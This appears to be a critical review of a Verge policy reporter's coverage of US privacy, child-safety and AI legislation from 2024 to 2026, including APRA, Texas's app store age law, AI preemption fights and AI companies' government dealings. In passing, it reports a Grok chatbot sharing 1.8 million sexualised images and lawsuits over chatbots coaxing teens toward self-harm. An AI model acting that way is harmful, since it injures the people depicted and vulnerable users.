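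Feiner reported the reaction on 24 June in a short post for The Verge, *Civil rights groups don’t like the latest version*. She wrote that APRA had seemed "the most promising privacy bill in a while" but that critics were panning the new draft. She quoted one statement, *Lawyers’ Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, in which the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the purpose of privacy is to ensure "that who we are cannot be used against us unfairly." The group asked members of Congress to vote against the bill unless it was changed to restore the civil rights provisions and close what the group considered privacy loopholes.

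The groups reason that a law that only limits how much data companies collect still lets them use lawfully collected data to treat people unequally. Existing civil rights laws prohibit some of that, but a rejected applicant rarely sees how an algorithm reached its decision, and without an assessment there may be no record to support a lawsuit.

Feiner's plural headline was justified, even though she quoted only one group. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024) had called the change "completely unacceptable" three days earlier. Other privacy advocates were angry too. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* described the bill in its headline as "impossible for civil society to support."

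The post does not include any supporters of the new draft or give a reason for the cuts. That is common in a post of this length, but here it leaves readers unable to tell whether the cuts were a concession to win votes or a change of mind. Axios gave a fuller account of the draft, including its new terms for state laws that protect children online.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee was supposed to vote on the bill on 27 June, but cancelled the session that day. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) Must Include Online Civil Rights* (2024) welcomed the cancellation, though the group wanted a federal privacy law. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

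### Age checks in the Texas app store law

With no general privacy law, states have passed narrower ones, many of them to protect children. Texas's App Store Accountability Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. Feiner (2025) reported on 23 December 2025 in *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* that Judge Robert Pitman had blocked the act with a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues.

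Feiner based the article on the order, in which Pitman compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door and requiring children to get permission both to enter and to buy a book. Because he thought the law restricted protected speech, he applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it. Pitman found that Texas had not shown this. He added that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, because the state had not proved that its methods served its goals. Texas already required age checks on pornography sites, so there was little unprotected speech left for the new law to cover.

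Feiner's article gives more space to the law's challengers than to the state. She quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that sued, calling the law "a broad censorship regime," and describes a separate suit by a student group. Only one sentence covers Texas's position, saying that the state considers the law constitutional. Attorney General Ken Paxton's office did not immediately respond to her, but she could have found the state's reasons in its court filings.

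Feiner covered the companies' interests better. Parent advocates developed the idea of checking ages in app stores, and Meta, Snap and X lobbied for it. The idea suits these companies because Apple and Google would have to do most of the checking. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, reportedly called the governor of Texas to try to stop the law. Google also opposed it but had come to accept a California version that requires less data. The article mentions that Meta also belongs to CCIA, but not that Meta's own trade group was therefore suing to stop a kind of law Meta had lobbied for.

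She also explained that a ruling about one state mattered elsewhere because Utah and Louisiana had passed similar laws, and a House subcommittee had recently advanced two bills that borrowed from the Texas and California models. Cook met the committee's leaders the day before the subcommittee voted.

Feiner warned that Texas could appeal to the Fifth Circuit, which "has a history of reversing blocks on internet regulations." About five months later, the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction against Texas's app age verification law. The court wrote that Texas had made "a strong showing" that it was likely to win, and described the law as a way to help parents supervise their children's downloads (Fifth Circuit, 2026). One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the sentence that lifted the injunction. CCIA's side then asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but it refused, so Texas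 can enforce the law while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). In July 2026, CCIA (2026) expected an expedited hearing in August.

The full Fifth Circuit has also agreed to reconsider another Texas law, which requires companies to filter what minors see online. A panel of the court had partly upheld a block on that law in July 2026, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

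## AI policy reporting: state laws, federal preemption and chatbots

Congress could override a state law like the Texas app store act by passing its own, since federal law prevails when the two conflict, a principle called preemption. Congress usually preempts state laws by setting a national rule and forbidding states to have different ones. Since 2025, some members of Congress have tried to preempt state laws on AI, at first with no national rule to replace them. Feiner has covered parts of that fight, as well as AI companies' other dealings with government.

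### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, with some exceptions. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants or tenants, so the moratorium would have covered much more than chatbots.

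The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from these bills. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that his first version would still have applied to every state, even those that didn't take the money. Cruz revised it after the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, raised concerns.

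MacDonough ruled on 21 June 2025 that the moratorium could stay (Hendrix, 2025, *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*). Feiner covered the decision for The Verge. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the decision a surprise. But under the ruling, according to the Brennan Center, the moratorium could affect only $500 million in new funding, while earlier language had put billions at risk. A large state might well have decided that its AI laws were worth more than its share of the $500 million.

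Despite the procedural win, the moratorium faced opposition from legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter version, but the deal did not last. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican opponents had argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

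The main argument for the moratorium was cost. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, warned that a patchwork of state and local rules would cost the industry billions of dollars and slow American AI development. It also reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, feared states could no longer enforce even basic consumer protection and fraud laws when an AI system was involved. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute answered that such laws would still apply to AI companies. If he was right, states could still have punished fraud committed with a chatbot. Either way, they could not have enforced rules on matters that older laws never addressed, such as safety testing of new models.

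Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, wrote the site's June 2025 feature on the moratorium, *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, for which she asked AI companies where they stood. OpenAI had lobbied publicly for a moratorium, citing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple had stayed largely quiet and did not answer her. A Perplexity spokesperson took no clear side but criticised OpenAI's nonprofit structure.

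In a short post that December, Feiner reported that a year-end push to override state AI laws was "officially dead."

### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

The next attempt at preemption also included national rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft mainly covered AI model safety and AI's effects on workers, and would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Two more members from each party supported it.

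Feiner's short post *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years* (2026) covered the draft and credited Politico. Its only argument comes from the sponsors, who wrote in a Bloomberg Law op-ed that a national standard was necessary to extend protections across state lines. Unlike Reason's argument, which is about companies' costs, theirs is about people in states with no AI laws. It is a weak argument for preemption, because Congress could protect those people by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. Preemption is needed only to stop states from going further, and the best reason for that is the cost of following many different rules.

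The post includes no argument for state authority, although Roll Call reported the same day that preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but Feiner may have posted before then.

Bullock (2026) raised a more detailed objection in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

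The sponsors changed it on 23 July, when Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Obernolte said the bill would require the largest developers to be transparent, accept independent evaluation and report serious safety incidents promptly.

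The bill's preemption is also narrower than the draft's. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, cited that change on Capitol Releases as a reason to take the bill seriously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and was still in committee in early September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers that day (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), so if the bill lapses, its sponsors would have to start again under new committee leaders.

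### New York's chatbot and data center bills

While Congress argued over preemption, New York's legislature passed the kind of child safety measure that Blackburn had wanted to protect. That June, Feiner (2026) reported that the bill would restrict AI companies from letting teenagers use chatbots that suggest they are human. Governor Kathy Hochul still had to sign it. Feiner added that families had sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots coaxed teenage users toward suicide or self-harm, and that some of the companies had settled.

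The headline describes the bill a little differently, as one that would bar chatbots "from acting like companions to kids." Unlike a rule against posing as human, a rule against companionship would prohibit a chatbot that reminds a teenager it is a machine but still acts as a friend who remembers yesterday's conversation and asks for another. The post is too short to show which rule the bill would impose.

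Feiner wrote an article about the legislature's one-year ban on new large data centers for The Verge on 5 June. The bill defines a large data center as one with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts. It requires the state's environmental agency to study how much electricity, water and land the centers use and how much they pollute. Companies planning a large data center would also have to hold and pay for a public hearing at least three months before approval.

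That article is part original reporting and part summary of other outlets' work. Feiner linked to the bill and got a comment from Hochul's spokesperson, who said only that the governor would review it. She took the main objection, made by a Long Island business group that preferred case-by-case decisions, from Politico, and credited Bloomberg Government for the governor's December deadline. She added that Maine's governor had vetoed a similar ban that spring because it did not exempt a project already planned.

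### AI companies and the federal government

Four days earlier, Feiner had published a better example of original reporting, *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*. The FTC had sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, and Bloomberg had outlined them in February. An anonymous industry source who had reviewed the letters gave The Verge new details, and the site verified the document. In the letters, which generally ran to more than 15 pages, the FTC asked about Microsoft's licensing terms, its Azure cloud service, and competing with companies that add AI features to products such as Microsoft 365.

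Feiner asked William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, what the questions meant. He said the references to AI could suggest that the agency saw AI as part of an illegal tying arrangement, in which a company makes customers take one product to get another. He added that agencies tend to gather this kind of information early in an investigation, and Feiner warned that the case might never lead to a complaint. Because the letters went to Microsoft's competitors, her source may have worked for a company that would gain from a complaint. Verifying the document reduces the risk that the source's interests distorted the story, but it does not show why the source came forward.

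On 2 June, Feiner reported that Trump had signed an executive order on testing AI models before release. Her first sentence calls it a "voluntary framework," though her headline, *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released*, makes it sound compulsory. Federal agencies were to work out how to assess models' hacking abilities, and companies could share a model up to 30 days before releasing it. An earlier version had allowed 14 to 90 days, according to The New York Times. Trump had put off signing that version because he worried it could get in the way of competing with China.

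The article is most useful on why the administration changed course after playing down safety concerns. Feiner suggested that one factor may have been Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to a limited group in April after saying the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. She quoted two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both praised the order and wanted Congress to make protections mandatory. She noted that groups that had fought limits on state AI laws were among those praising it. She quoted no AI company, though the order asked companies to do most of the sharing.

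Feiner mentioned that companies taking part could get confidentiality protections. Secrecy became a bigger issue in August, when the White House would not publish the testing framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

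By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. From July to September, Nvidia spent $2.2 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent $2.1 million, both company records, The Verge (2026) reported. After the midterm elections, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker of the House, promised to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

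Feiner's most critical article on AI that spring was *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, published in The Verge on 19 May. It covers the Take It Down Act, a law already in force that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a request. The FTC can seek more than $53,000 for each violation. Feiner wrote in her own voice that such laws can push companies to remove lawful posts, and that the Trump administration could use this one against political enemies while sparing friendly platforms.

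Feiner's strongest source was Mary Anne Franks, who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that fights image-based sexual abuse. Because Franks advocates for victims, her doubts about the law carried more weight than a technology company's would have. She thought Trump's joke that he would use the law for himself meant his administration would not enforce it in a principled way. She was also suspicious because large platforms, which usually resist regulation, had supported it. Feiner included statements from Meta, Snap and TikTok about their efforts against such images. She also cited a New York Times analysis that found X's chatbot Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

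*AI has a water problem — Google thinks it has a fix*, from 3 June, gives more space to Google's view than to its critics'. Feiner interviewed Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, about the company's promise that by 2030 it will replenish more water than its data centers use. Townsend said the worries about water were valid but that the centers used less than people might think. Feiner noted that some researchers considered Google's earlier estimates misleading because they left out indirect water use, and Townsend defended the company's accounting. The article quotes no independent expert on the new promise.

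Her short posts from the same weeks cover more of these dealings. She relayed a NOTUS report that Altman had talked to the Trump administration about the government taking a stake in OpenAI. Feiner (2026) also summarised the Justice Department's attempt to get the NAACP's pollution lawsuit over gas turbines at xAI's Mississippi data center dismissed. The department argued that shutting off the turbines would endanger national security because the military relies on Grok.

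### Who covers AI at The Verge

The Verge had separate reporters for AI and policy before Field arrived. Feiner was already covering policy when the site hired Kylie Robison as senior AI reporter in April 2024. Field later took over the senior AI job. Like Feiner, she came from CNBC, where she had been the AI reporter, according to her speaker profile for SABEW, an association of business journalists. The profile lists her subjects as the biggest names in AI, shifts of power in the industry and the technology's effects on society.

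Field usually approaches AI stories through the companies and Feiner through the government, as they did with Mythos. In April 2026, Field discussed the model and Anthropic's competition on the podcast Today Explained, while Feiner posted about a rally for AI protections that Senator Bernie Sanders held with labour leaders, according to The Verge (2026). Feiner started covering Mythos in June, once it had begun to influence federal policy.

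The moratorium was a partial exception because Field wrote the feature on it, even though it was a matter for Congress. A third reporter, Tina Nguyen, who writes The Verge's newsletter on technology and the Trump administration, covered the political groups that AI companies backed in the midterms. Nguyen (2026) described in *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections* how these groups were spending millions to attack congressional candidates and each other.
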